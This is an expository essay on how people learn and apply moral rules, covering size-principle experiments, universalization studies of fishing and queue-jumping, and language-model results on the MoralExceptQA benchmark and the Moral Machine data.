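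A single example of allowing harm would lead the learner to infer the wider rule instead, because the narrower rule doesn't cover it. This matters because people also learn many wide rules. May points out that we often wrong each other through omissions and foreseeable side effects, such as by not paying a debt or forgetting a birthday.

Nichols applies the same argument to the distinction between means and side effects. The harms a person causes intentionally are a subset of the harms she foresees, so a learner who hears only about intended harms should infer a rule against intended harms only. If he is right, people could have learned something like the doctrine of double effect, and we can't tell from their verdicts on trolley cases whether they learned it or were born with it.

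The 8 to 1 advantage depends on two assumptions. One is that the examples are a random draw from everything the rule forbids. But parents comment on what they notice, and a child who hits is much easier to notice than one who stands by. If parents would have mentioned only hitting and biting under either rule, both rules give the three examples the same probability, and the advantage disappears.

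The other assumption is that the child is already choosing between these two rules. A rule that forbids only the three acts the child heard about is smaller still, and its likelihood of $(1/3)^3$ is higher than that of either rule. Partington and colleagues acknowledge, drawing on earlier work on how children learn words, that if every logically possible hypothesis starts out equally probable, the best one never generalises. Something has to make "doing harm" a more natural candidate than a list of three incidents. The size principle explains much less about where children get their candidate rules than about how they choose among them, and a nativist can reasonably say that innate knowledge fills this gap.

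### Teaching people invented rules

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed the size principle as an alternative both to an innate moral grammar and to the view that emotions produce such distinctions. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes their experiments, in which participants saw examples of people violating an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When all the examples involved someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts and outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome. They applied it to such failures only if the examples had included some.

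The size principle predicts this, but other explanations are possible. In the same experiments, people inferred from a single violation that a rule was about acts. With the sizes of 4 and 8 used above, one example favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1, which would leave a third of the probability on the wider one. People therefore seem to have expected rules to be about acts before they saw any examples. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, accept that there is such a bias but argue that people learn it. On their account, most of the rules people meet are about acts, so people come to believe that rules in general are. Ayars and Nichols call this belief an overhypothesis. If they are right, people who had mostly met rules against allowing an outcome should expect a new rule to cover allowing as well. That result would not show that experience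 created the usual expectation, because experience could also adjust an innate default.

The blogger finds the participants' caution sensible for arbitrary rules but doubts that moral rules are arbitrary. People can ask what a moral rule is for and apply it wherever it serves that purpose, much as a student who sees why the formula for a parallelogram's area works can use the idea on other shapes. A minimal pair could test this. Two groups would see the same three examples of people leaving a gate open, but only one would learn that the rule keeps sheep off the road. If that group also condemned someone who walked past an open gate without closing it, the number of cases a rule covers would be only part of what determines judgments about new cases.

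Partington and colleagues tested the size principle quantitatively. Their 480 adult participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, Hibbles and Glerks, some of whom wore ribbons. They then watched a video in which four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, were each labelled as breaking a rule, and judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too. If the sampled group makes up a share $s$ of the island, the size principle favours a rule for that group alone over a rule for both groups by $(1/s)^4$ to 1, or 625 to 1 for a group of 20 per cent.

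| Sampled group's share of the island | Rule applies to the other group: model with no prior preference | Rule applies to the other group: adults' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' judgments move in the predicted direction, and an automatic tendency to tie rules to groups wouldn't explain why the size of the group mattered. But the judgments move much less than the model predicts. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a preference for rules that apply to everyone. A single preference shared by everybody can't explain the figures in the table, though, because it would have to favour the general rule by about 240 to 1 in the top row, 10 to 1 in the middle and 2 to 1 at the bottom.

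Other changes to the model fit the data better. If people had no preference but gave the four examples together only six-tenths of the weight of one independent example, the model would predict 28, 40 and 47 per cent, which is very close to the results. But when the island has only one group, this version predicts that 50 per cent of judgments will apply the rule to an outsider, and about 70 per cent did. Another possibility is that a quarter of the participants ignored the groups and concluded that ribbons were forbidden.

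Repairs like these are easy to devise once the results are known, but they predict different results if people see eight examples from the 20 per cent group instead of four. If people share a preference of 240 to 1, almost nobody would still apply the rule to the other group. If people underweight examples, about 13 per cent of judgments would still apply it. If a quarter of participants ignore the groups, the figure would stay at about a quarter.

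The poverty argument is about children, and the evidence from children is less clear. Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged five to eight. The seven- and eight-year-olds responded rather like the adults. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, including in 66 per cent of judgments when the examples came from the 20 per cent group. Their judgments showed no reliable sensitivity to group size, though the way they worded the rule showed some. If three-year-olds understand subtle limits on rules, a statistical account makes it hard to explain why five- and six-year-olds use the statistics so little here.

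No list of rules covers everything, so people also need a default for cases that no rule mentions. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, studied how people choose one. They told adults about a farm with four barns and a book containing the only two rules for its mice. If the book allowed mice into the red and yellow barns, participants thought the green barn was off limits, giving a visit an average rating of 1.93 on a six-point scale of permissibility. If it banned mice from the red and yellow barns, the average was 5.74. Mikhail and Nichols, who both worked on the paper, explain such defaults differently. Mikhail treats them as part of the moral grammar. Nichols thinks people work them out by assuming that a knowledgeable teacher is trying to be helpful. Such a teacher would have no reason to list two permissions if everything were permitted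 anyway.

When the book said that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, adults tended to think that the green one was not forbidden. In preliminary results from 103 children aged four to six, the children drew the opposite conclusion. They may have a different default, or they may just understand "have to" differently. Either way, a fourth barn is a new case of a very familiar kind, and seeing that the book doesn't mention it takes no interpretation.

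### Learning whose welfare counts

Rules about acts leave out much of what children have to learn, including how far to favour a brother over a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, set out a model of how someone might learn this by watching other people choose. Each person $i$ in the model gets utility from her own welfare $R_i$ and from that of others:

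$$U_i=(1-\gamma_i)R_i+\gamma_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}R_j$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is how much she cares about other people overall, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much she cares about person $j$ in particular. Among 20 people there are 380 of these particular weights. A learner who had somehow memorised them all would still know nothing about how anyone would treat a newcomer. The model therefore derives them from a few principles:

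$$\alpha_{ij}=\phi_{ij}+\sum_{p} w_i^{p}\,f^{p}(i,j)$$

For each principle $p$, $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if the two people stand in the relation that corresponds to $p$ and 0 if they don't, and $w_i^p$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to that relation. The relations are kinship, membership of the same group, direct reciprocity (as between friends), indirect reciprocity (belonging to the same cooperative community), and being another person. A sixth principle, concern for oneself, determines $\gamma_i$. The term $\phi_{ij}$ represents feelings about a particular person that no principle accounts for.

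Suppose Ruth gives kinship a weight of 0.3 and all people 0.2, and no other relation applies. Her brother's welfare then counts for 0.5 and a stranger's for 0.2. If she can give either 10 units of welfare to her brother or 15 to a stranger, she compares 5 with 3 and will probably help her brother. The stranger would have to gain more than 25 units for her to be more likely to help the stranger. Someone who watches her choose learns a little about how she values kin in general, and can guess how she would treat a cousin who has never come up.

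The learner uses Bayes' theorem to infer people's weights from their choices, allowing for the fact that people don't always choose the option with the higher utility. It assumes that members of a group have similar weights and estimates the group's average along with each individual's weights, so it can use observations of one member to improve its estimates for the others. It also has to infer who is friends with whom, since it can't observe friendship directly.

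Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran this learner on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. It observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. It soon estimated their weights well but stayed very uncertain about the other group. It was slow to identify friendships and made more mistakes about them.

All the paper's results come from simulations, and none are compared with human judgments. The simulated agents chose according to the same six principles that the learner assumed, so the learner only had to find the right weights. The simulation shows that these weights can be learned from limited and lopsided evidence, which is a requirement for any explanation of how people acquire them. But it gives no reason to think that people use these six principles. A simple first test on people could be to show participants a few of Ruth's choices and ask them what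 she would do for the cousin.

In the model, learners also form their own values by moving towards the values of people they care about and adjusting their principles to fit their attachments to particular people. In one simulation, a quarter of the agents in each generation became attached to someone at random, often from the other group, and impartial values prevailed after three generations. When the agents instead became attached to those they met most often, impartial values took about ten generations to prevail. When agents didn't adjust their principles to fit their attachments, almost nothing changed.

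May notes that American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades across many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so generational turnover can't explain much of the change. Many people seem to have changed their minds when someone they already loved came out. The size principle doesn't easily explain this, since nobody had given them new examples of a rule. The adjustment to attachments fits it well, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had attitudes to same-sex marriage in mind as something for their model to explain, so the fit is accommodation. It would be more impressive if the model correctly predicted how far people's concern spreads to strangers after they become close to one member of an unfamiliar group.

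### Whether there are principles to find

The size principle and the Kleiman-Weiner model both assume that there is a rule or a set of weights to learn, which moral particularists doubt. Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, argues that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention a case of this kind that is a problem for their own model. Parents may usually put their own child first, but not when chaperoning a school outing, yet the model would add the same weight for kinship in both situations. One could add an exception for official duties, but a particularist would expect no list of exceptions to be complete. Dancy says only that a reliable moral judge "gets it right case by case", because she has a broad range of sensitivities and misses nothing relevant (quoted in Leibowitz 2014, *Explaining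 Moral Knowledge*).

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have objected that nobody could learn morality if right acts had nothing in common except that they were right. People learn words such as "right" from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones, often in agreement with each other. The three philosophers conclude that right acts must share some pattern that learners can pick up.

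Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge imagine Wanda, a person of practical wisdom who visits an entirely alien culture. They think she should be able to tell right from wrong there once she has all the non-moral facts. To explain this, they suppose that she already knows every kind of consideration that could matter and how these interact, so she can go through them like a checklist and deduce the answer from an exceptionless principle.

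Leibowitz replies on behalf of the particularists that skills also extend to new situations. An experienced off-road motorcyclist can handle terrain she hasn't ridden before, though if it is very strange she copes less well until she has practised. People can also recognise a dangerous act without a complete list of what makes acts dangerous. Leibowitz also questions whether practical wisdom has to work in a radically alien place. Someone whose judgment was excellent everywhere else might still count as wise even if they couldn't judge what to do there. And if the checklist is meant to describe how people's minds work, philosophers can't establish it by reflection alone.

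I think Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there must be a pattern, but it needn't be one that anybody could write down as a manageable set of principles. People might judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember, and networks trained on very large numbers of judgments can produce verdicts on new cases without anyone supplying the principles. For a psychologist, the question is then whether people's judgments can be described much more briefly than by listing the cases.

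(The philosophers in this dispute are mostly concerned with moral knowledge, and so with correct judgments. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, objects to treating intuitions as evidence for principles of right and wrong. A psychological model treats them only as evidence about the people who have them, so it escapes that objection.)

The experiments with invented rules show that people can learn principles from examples, but not that ordinary moral judgment depends on principles, because the researchers put a simple rule there for people to find. Testing whether it does requires cases where principles and resemblance predict different judgments. Suppose people see examples of a rule about causing damage, all set in kitchens, and then judge cases in a hospital, on a submarine and in a society with no private property. If they have learned a principle, their answers should stay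 about equally firm across these settings, as long as it is clear who caused what. If they rely on resemblance, they should hesitate and disagree more as the settings get stranger.

Researchers could also count the exceptions. They would fit a set of principles to one batch of cases, use it to predict judgments on the next, add whatever conditions it needed, and repeat with new cases. The additions should become rare if there is a manageable set of principles, but if Dancy is right, the tenth batch will need about as many as the second. A list that kept growing would not prove him right, since the researchers might have started with the wrong features, but after enough batches it would be hard to keep believing that they would soon find a short one.

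## Cases that familiar rules do not settle: universalization and rule-breaking

People would not need an endless list of exceptions if they could work out rules as needed. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that when no familiar rule covers an act, people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. They call this universalization. The most famous related idea in philosophy is Kant's categorical imperative, and an everyday version explains why nobody should pick the flowers in a public park.

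The words "felt free to" matter. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but nobody concludes that becoming a dentist is wrong. Everyone already feels free to become one, and most people choose something else. The relevant number is therefore how many people would do the thing if they saw nothing wrong with it. Levine and colleagues call these people interested parties and write their number as $n_i$.

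Most wrongs don't need this kind of reasoning. Every robbery makes somebody worse off, so a person who only counts harms will condemn it too. Levine and colleagues concentrated on threshold problems, in which a few people can do something harmlessly but everyone suffers if many do it. Their model gives the probability that someone will judge the act acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

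Here $U(n)$ is everyone's total welfare when $n$ people act, so $U(0)-U(n_i)$ is the welfare that would be lost if all the interested parties acted. The model has two free parameters, $\tau$ and $\beta$. A larger $\tau$ makes judgments depend more on that loss, and $\beta$ determines how readily people accept the act when nothing would be lost.

Levine and colleagues compared the universalization model with four alternatives. An outcome-based model replaces the hypothetical loss with the actual effect of one more person acting. A pessimistic version assumes that all the interested parties will act anyway, so one more person matters only if his action might be decisive. In a rule-based model, the verdict depends on whether a rule forbids the act, and in a norm-based model it depends on how many other people seem to think the act is wrong.

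### A better fishing hook

Twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook comes on the market that would let each of them catch far more. No harm results if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and has asked everyone else about it. In one version, none of the other 19 is interested. In the other, all 19 would like to use it, but each has decided not to because of the fish. No rule forbids the hook, and in both versions John knows that nobody else will use it, so his using it would be equally harmless.

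Levine and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and analysed answers from the roughly 600 who passed the control questions. John's act was acceptable to 76 per cent when nobody else was interested in using the hook, and to 44 per cent when everyone was. The outcome-based and rule-based models predict no difference. The pessimistic model also predicts none, because if 19 others were about to use the hook, the fish would be doomed whatever John did.

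This experiment does not rule out the norm-based model, because people who refrain from something they want may well think it is wrong. Levine and colleagues therefore ran another, with 250 participants after exclusions. In this one, everyone would like to use the hook but refrains out of a personal commitment to traditional fishing, and the others do not know of any danger to the fish. In one version, the fish will die out if more than five people use the hook. In the other, any number of people can use it safely.

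| Comparison | Outcome, pessimistic and rule models | Norm model | Universalization | Participants answering "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else interested, or 19 others interested | no difference | fewer accept with 19 | fewer accept with 19 | 76%, 44% |
| Everyone interested: fragile lake, or safe lake | no difference | no difference | fewer accept on fragile lake | 51%, 93% |

With two free parameters, the universalization model can match the first experiment's 76 and 44 per cent exactly, so those figures test only the direction of the difference. Fitting the model to them gives a $\beta$ of about −1.15 and a $\tau$ of about 1.39, if the death of the fish counts as a loss of 1. With these values the model predicts 44 per cent acceptance for the fragile lake in the second experiment, and more than 76 per cent for the safe one, where everybody would gain from the hook. The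 observed 51 and 93 per cent are reasonably close, given that the other holidaymakers now have different reasons for holding back. A norm-based model fitted to the first experiment would predict 44 per cent for both lakes.

### Free-riding and bad examples

Participants might simply object to free-riding, since John gets his extra fish only because other people hold back. This would explain the results for both lakes, because his catch on the safe lake doesn't depend on anyone's restraint. It also fits the reasons people endorsed. In a separate group, 56 per cent found unfairness a convincing explanation of why John's act was wrong, although 86 per cent were convinced by the explanation that the results would be bad if everyone did it.

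Levine and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whose welfare counts, and it also bears on this objection. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise both his profits and the fishermen's, but if too many people use it, the fish will die. John doesn't need the fish, so his profit doesn't depend on the fishermen's restraint. Even so, acceptance of his using the oil was 71 per cent when the fishermen weren't interested in it and 42 per cent when they were. This counts against the free-riding explanation and against some Kantians' view that an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everybody did it.

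A looser idea of fairness, that John allows himself something the others deny themselves, doesn't fit all the results. He does that on the safe lake too, and 93 per cent of people didn't mind. To fit, the objection would have to be that John takes a liberty which not everyone could safely take, and that is hardly different from universalization. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) explains universalization in just these terms, as a check on whether someone is claiming a privilege that he couldn't grant to everyone.

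Participants might also have worried that John would set a bad example, even though they accepted that nobody else was going to use the hook. In a later story, a boy takes a stone from a path while he is alone, so he can't influence anyone. Adults still judged his action differently depending on how many other children wanted a stone.

The equation assumes that people know which principle to universalize. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle might be that anyone may use the hook, that anyone may use it on 17 July, or that anyone called John may use it. Only some of these principles would ruin the lake if everyone acted on them. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem. For now, the researcher picks the sensible principle, much as researchers code the features of a vignette for other rule models.

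### How many people universalize

To study individuals, Levine and colleagues asked 350 people to judge the fishing story six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 interested parties. Some participants read about a fragile lake, where the harm began at about four users and was complete at seven. Others read about a lake where it began at ten and was complete at 13. The answers for seven and eight interested parties are the most informative because that many users would destroy the fragile lake but leave the other unharmed. Acceptance fell most steeply around whichever threshold the participants had read about, whereas the norm-based model predicts the same judgments for both lakes.

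Most individuals, however, never changed their answer. Fifty-five per cent of participants judged John's act acceptable every time, and 18 per cent judged it unacceptable every time. The remaining 27 per cent gave answers that varied with the number of interested parties. An equation fitted to the average of all participants would therefore wrongly describe most of them as changing their answers.

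Levine and colleagues fitted their equation only to the 27 per cent of people whose answers varied. This selection guarantees that the curve will change, but not that it will drop at the threshold. A single pair of values for $\tau$ and $\beta$ worked for both lakes. They also asked a new group how much better or worse off the fishermen would be with various numbers of hooks in use. When they replaced the idealised sharp drop in the equation with these ratings, the Akaike information criterion fell from 621 to 609. The criterion is −2 times Akaike's estimate of predictive accuracy, so lower is better. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the log-likelihood rose by 6. The ratings provide a useful check because they came from people who had not judged John's act.

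The share of people who universalize is uncertain. The differences between groups in the first two fishing experiments were 32 and 42 percentage points, both higher than 27 per cent. People who judge six nearly identical stories in a row may repeat themselves, as Hauser and colleagues suspected of those who judged both Ned and Oscar in one session, and that would make 27 per cent too low. Others may vary their answers out of carelessness, which would make it too high. Levine and colleagues had preregistered the experiment, but they excluded half of the people they recruited for failing control questions, so the percentages describe careful readers who accepted every premise of the story.

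The 18 per cent who always objected may have been thinking about outcomes. Among the people who rated the fishermen's welfare, 14.6 per cent thought that even one hook would do harm, and an outcome-based model predicts that anyone who believes this will condemn John regardless of what the others want. The two percentages are similar, but they come from different people. Asking the same participants both questions would show whether those who always object are the ones who expect harm from a single hook.

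### Children and the path of stones

Kohlberg placed universalization at the last of six stages of moral development and thought that people usually needed training in philosophy to reach it. He had relied on justifications, whereas Levine and colleagues looked at the judgments of 191 children aged four to eleven. In one of their stories, some children walk home along a path made of rocks, and Jimmy would like a rock for his collection. In one version, nobody else wants a rock. In the other, all the children want one but have decided to leave the rocks so that the path stays intact.

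When judging the first story they heard, the children were more likely to say that Jimmy's act was okay if only he wanted a rock. The effect was fairly small and didn't change reliably with age. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice. Another 26 accepted the act only when nobody else wanted a rock, as the model predicts, and 11 did the reverse. The difference between these two groups is 15 children, or 8 per cent of the 180.

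This is some evidence against Kohlberg, but weak evidence for universalization, because the norm-based model fits just as well. A child might have thought taking a rock was wrong because everybody else had decided to leave the rocks alone. The experiment had no equivalent of the safe lake, such as a path that mends itself overnight. Levine and colleagues warn that they didn't test the full range of their model's predictions with children.

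### Jumping the queue

No rule covered the fishing hook, and the vignettes stated exactly how many hooks would ruin the lake. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studied a familiar rule, waiting in line, and left people to imagine the consequences. Participants watched short videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water, collect it and carry it to a bucket. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. Forty-nine people rated how morally acceptable this was, from −50 to 50. Another 50 rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave the line.

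The maps differ in how many water sources there are, where they are, and how easily the characters can reach them. With water all over the map, everyone could leave the queue and save time. If the only well is at the end of a narrow passage, a rush would delay everyone. Kwon and colleagues simulated the rush on a computer. At every step, each simulated character takes the shortest route to its goal and treats the others as fixed obstacles. They defined the universalizability of leaving the queue as the change in everyone's total time compared with an orderly queue, averaged over five simulations. These scores correlated at 0.84 with people's estimates of what would happen.

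Kwon and colleagues also measured how the one queue-jumper actually affected total waiting time, other characters' places in the order, their delays, and the gap between the first and last to finish. They then used linear regression to predict each map's average moral rating.

| Predictors | Correlation with moral ratings | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Universalizability alone | 0.65 | 42% |
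| Actual change in total waiting time alone | 0.73 | 53% |
| All four actual outcomes | 0.84 | 70% |
| All four outcomes and universalizability | 0.89 | 79% |

Universalizability on its own did worse than a single measure of what actually happened. On one map, the characters would have had enough room to sort themselves out if everyone had left the queue, but the one who did leave slowed down many of the others. People disapproved, and a model that considers only what would happen if everyone left misses the reason. On another map, a character slipped into a narrow passage ahead of his turn. This reduced total waiting time, improved equality and caused little delay, yet people thought it was wrong. The actual outcomes don't explain that judgment, but things would have gone badly if everyone had rushed into the passage.

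The gain from 70 to 79 per cent is respectable, but Kwon and colleagues estimated the regression weights from the same 39 ratings they were predicting. The model that includes universalizability still has the better Akaike score, 314 against 326. A harder test would be to fit the weights without the narrow-passage maps and then predict the ratings for those maps. The weight for universalizability stayed positive and significant whichever outcome measure Kwon and colleagues removed. The weight for delays changed sign when they removed total waiting time, as often happens when two predictors measure nearly the same thing.

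On the same map, people also thought the hypothetical rush would go better or worse depending on how things had turned out for the single queue-jumper they had watched. Some of what looks like universalization may therefore be a reaction to the actual outcome.

In separate regressions for each participant, universalizability was a significant predictor for 64 per cent. The figure in the fishing study was 27 per cent, but the two measure different things, because a hundred-point scale can register a slight influence that would not change a yes/no answer. No participant condemned all 39 cases, so none treated the rule against queue-jumping as absolute.

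### When to use which method

If people sometimes universalize, sometimes weigh outcomes and sometimes follow a rule, a complete theory has to predict which they will do. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, set out one approach, mainly as a proposal for AI systems but based on research about people. They treat the agreement that everyone affected would reach, given unlimited time and information, as the ideal. Universalizing, following a rule and imagining a negotiation are cheaper ways of approximating it. A reasoner should pick the method $m$ that maximises

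$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is what person $i$ gains from it, and $C$ is the cost in time and effort. The gains are multiplied together, so an arrangement that leaves one person with almost nothing scores badly even if it is generous to the rest.

A theory with this many methods can accommodate almost any set of answers unless it specifies in advance who will use which method. The formula doesn't yet predict that 27 per cent of people will universalize about a fishing hook, because nobody has measured how much time and effort each method takes. But it does suggest that more people will universalize when the lake feeds a whole town than when it supplies a summer hobby, and that fewer will when they have only a few seconds to answer. If neither change affected how many people universalized, it would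 be hard to see what the formula explained.

### MoralExceptQA and MoralCoT

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) turned experiments on rule-breaking into a test for language models. Their dataset, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 vignettes about three rules and, for each vignette, the share of participants who thought breaking the rule was okay.

- Sixty-six vignettes are about jumping a queue. For example, 88 per cent of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first at a deli, but only 5 per cent would let someone skip ahead because of a flight that leaves in three hours.
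- Fifty-four are about damaging a neighbour's property. A stranger offers Hank between $100 and $1 million to do something to his neighbour's house, such as painting the front door blue or breaking all the windows, or threatens to kill his son if he refuses.
- Twenty-eight are about a rule invented for the study, which bans jumping into the pool like a cannonball at a summer camp. Its purpose is either to keep splashes off the children's art or to spare the art class the noise. Seventy per cent would excuse a child who is escaping from a bee.

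A language model has to give the majority's verdict, which is "okay" in 58 of the vignettes. Jin and colleagues also devised a prompting method, MoralCoT, that takes the model through the steps people are thought to follow. They first ask it about the rule's purpose, whether the act would go against that purpose, and who would gain or lose. They include each answer in the next prompt, and finally ask whether breaking the rule is okay, all things considered. The steps come from contractualist theories, in which an act is permissible if those affected would agree to it, and don't include asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

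Jin and colleagues used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Their main measure was weighted F1. For each verdict, "okay" and "not okay", an F1 score combines the share of the model's uses of that verdict that are correct with the share of the true cases it identifies. Weighted F1 averages the two scores according to how common each verdict is. Cross-entropy compares the model's probabilities with the actual split among participants, and lower is better.

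| Method | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not okay" | 46.0 | 60.8% | 0.70 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 53.9 | 64.4% | 1.59 |
| Delphi++, trained on crowd judgments | 58.3 | 62.2% | 1.34 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 3.20 |

MoralCoT raised F1 by more than 10 points but accuracy by less than 2, and the reported figures let us work out why. When asked directly, InstructGPT almost always judged that the rule should be followed. It found about 6 of the 58 permissible exceptions and wrongly allowed about 1 other. With MoralCoT it found about 24 and wrongly allowed about 17, so it gained about 18 correct exceptions but made about 16 new mistakes. This is better than becoming more lenient at random, since changing 34 randomly chosen refusals to permissions would have been right only about 13 times. But the improvement is much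 less impressive than the F1 scores suggest, and of the methods Jin and colleagues tested, MoralCoT was the worst at predicting how divided people are.

Nearly all of the gain came from queues, the rule that people write about most, where F1 rose from 42 to 62. On property, F1 barely moved, from 70.0 to 70.7, and always answering "not okay" scores 70.6. On cannonballing, the only rule that can't have been in the model's training data, F1 rose from 50 to 54, but InstructGPT's score varied by more than that between paraphrases of the same prompt.

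Jin and colleagues conclude that modelling human reasoning "might be necessary" to capture this flexibility, but their error analysis gives reason to doubt it. InstructGPT's answers to the intermediate questions were better than chance on who would lose and who would benefit. It was right 40 per cent of the time about whether the act went against the rule's purpose, compared with 37 per cent for random answers. In the theory, people use a rule's purpose to decide when they may break it, so if MoralCoT had worked by reproducing that process, it should have needed correct answers about purpose. It might have helped just by making the model write about the situation before answering. Jin and colleagues could have tested this by asking the same number of questions drawn from another theory or about irrelevant details.

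They also found that 79 per cent of InstructGPT's explanations of its direct verdicts quoted the literal rule without mentioning what was special about the situation. In vignettes set in a bathroom queue, the more similarly two cases were worded, the more similar its verdicts on them were, with a correlation of 0.90. Across the whole set the correlation was only 0.19, so wording can't explain all of its verdicts.

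### The same vignettes with newer models

The scores from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, ran MoralExceptQA on 13 newer models with publicly available weights and report a weighted F1 of 0.72 in English, compared with 0.64 for MoralCoT. They told the models to reason step by step but didn't supply Jin and colleagues' sequence of questions. The higher score is evidence against the idea that a model needs those questions. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) adds similar evidence from other moral datasets. It compares eleven ways of prompting four families of more recent models, and short prompts with worked examples did better than reasoning in several stages.

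The newer models may have an unfair advantage, however, because they may have seen the vignettes in training. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their variations were unlikely to appear in any training data, but they also put the vignettes and the human answers online, where they could be collected to train later models. Farid and colleagues compared the answers of one model, OLMo-2, with its public training data. Only about 3 per cent of the model's English text matched training documents word for word, and correct answers matched no more often than incorrect ones. This makes it unlikely that the model was copying explanations. It doesn't show whether the vignettes were in the data, and a model that had memorised a "yes" or "no" could still write a new explanation for it. There doesn't seem to be a published search for the vignettes in training data, so it is safest to assume that recent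 models could have seen them.

Every model that Farid and colleagues tested on MoralExceptQA scored higher in English than in the five other languages they tried. The gap may reflect a weakness in the models, but the human answers came from people living in the United States, and Hindi or Arabic speakers might disagree with them about cutting in line.

For their 2025 proposal, Levine and colleagues developed prompts on 130 vignettes close to the earlier experiments, then tested them on 240 new cases of their own. In these, an AI agent has to decide, for example, whether to open a protected file when it can't reach the file's owner. This improves on the work of Jin and colleagues, who kept no separate cases for developing their prompts. In half of the new cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models did poorly on these cases when told to reason from rules, and almost perfectly when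 told to imagine a negotiation between the people affected. But the researchers set the correct answers themselves, and for these cases they were the answers that such a negotiation would give. The result shows that models can follow contractualist reasoning when told to. Testing whether that reasoning predicts human judgment would require asking people to judge the 240 cases.

### Choosing cases in advance

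The 250 people who judged the fragile and safe lakes provide better evidence about mechanism than the 148 vignettes do, because Levine and colleagues chose the two lakes to set universalization against its last remaining rival. One can work out how informative a case will be before asking anybody. If one model predicts that a share $p$ of people will accept the act, and another predicts $q$, then each answer adds on average

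$$D=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first model, provided that the first model is right. For the safe lake, universalization fitted to the earlier experiment predicts at least 76 per cent and the norm-based model 44 per cent. With those figures $D$ is about 0.21, so 20 participants would typically shift the odds by about 70 to 1. For the fragile lake both models predict 44 per cent, $D$ is zero, and a thousand participants would not help to decide between them.

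Researchers could do this calculation for every candidate vignette and keep those with the largest $D$. This only works if each model gives a number, which is a good reason to write models as equations. Researchers also need to publish the predictions before they collect any answers. Levine and colleagues preregistered most of the fishing experiments, but estimated $\tau$ and $\beta$ from the answers afterwards. Somebody could now fix those values and predict judgments about a different threshold problem, such as a shared well. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues' regression weights for the queue predict a rating for any map, so a critic could design 20 new maps on which universalizability and the actual outcomes imply opposite judgments, and post the predicted ratings before showing the maps to anyone.

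If researchers post a vignette alongside its predicted answer, both may end up in the training data of the next language model. They can avoid this by depositing both in a time-stamped archive that stays private until they have run the test.

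## The Moral Machine data: simple models against a neural network

Levine and colleagues could use two lakes to separate universalization from the norm-based model because they already knew which models they wanted to compare. A researcher who doesn't know the rival models could instead collect judgments on a vast number of cases, use a flexible model to find regularities in them, and then try to put those regularities into words. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, has collected enough judgments for this.

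### One accident in millions of versions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the decisions made by visitors to the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. A visitor sees two pictures of a car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course it kills one group, and if it swerves it kills the other. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that includes a girl, an old man, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

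Each session has thirteen dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other twelve focus on six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: male or female, young or old, fit or less fit, high or low status, human or animal, and more lives or fewer. The site draws these twelve from about 26 million possibilities. It also randomizes which group the car is heading for, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

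The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The participants were people who came across it and chose to take part, so they may not be representative of their countries. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones.

The data have two advantages for testing models. The program that generates a dilemma also records its features, so nobody has to read a vignette and decide what counts as an urgent need. And nobody picked the individual dilemmas to suit a theory of how people judge them. The drawback is that every dilemma is a version of the same accident, in which nobody has made a promise, told a lie or agreed to take a risk. (The format is easy to reuse, and researchers have since given it to language models, 52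 of them in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*.)

### Predicting a person's next five answers
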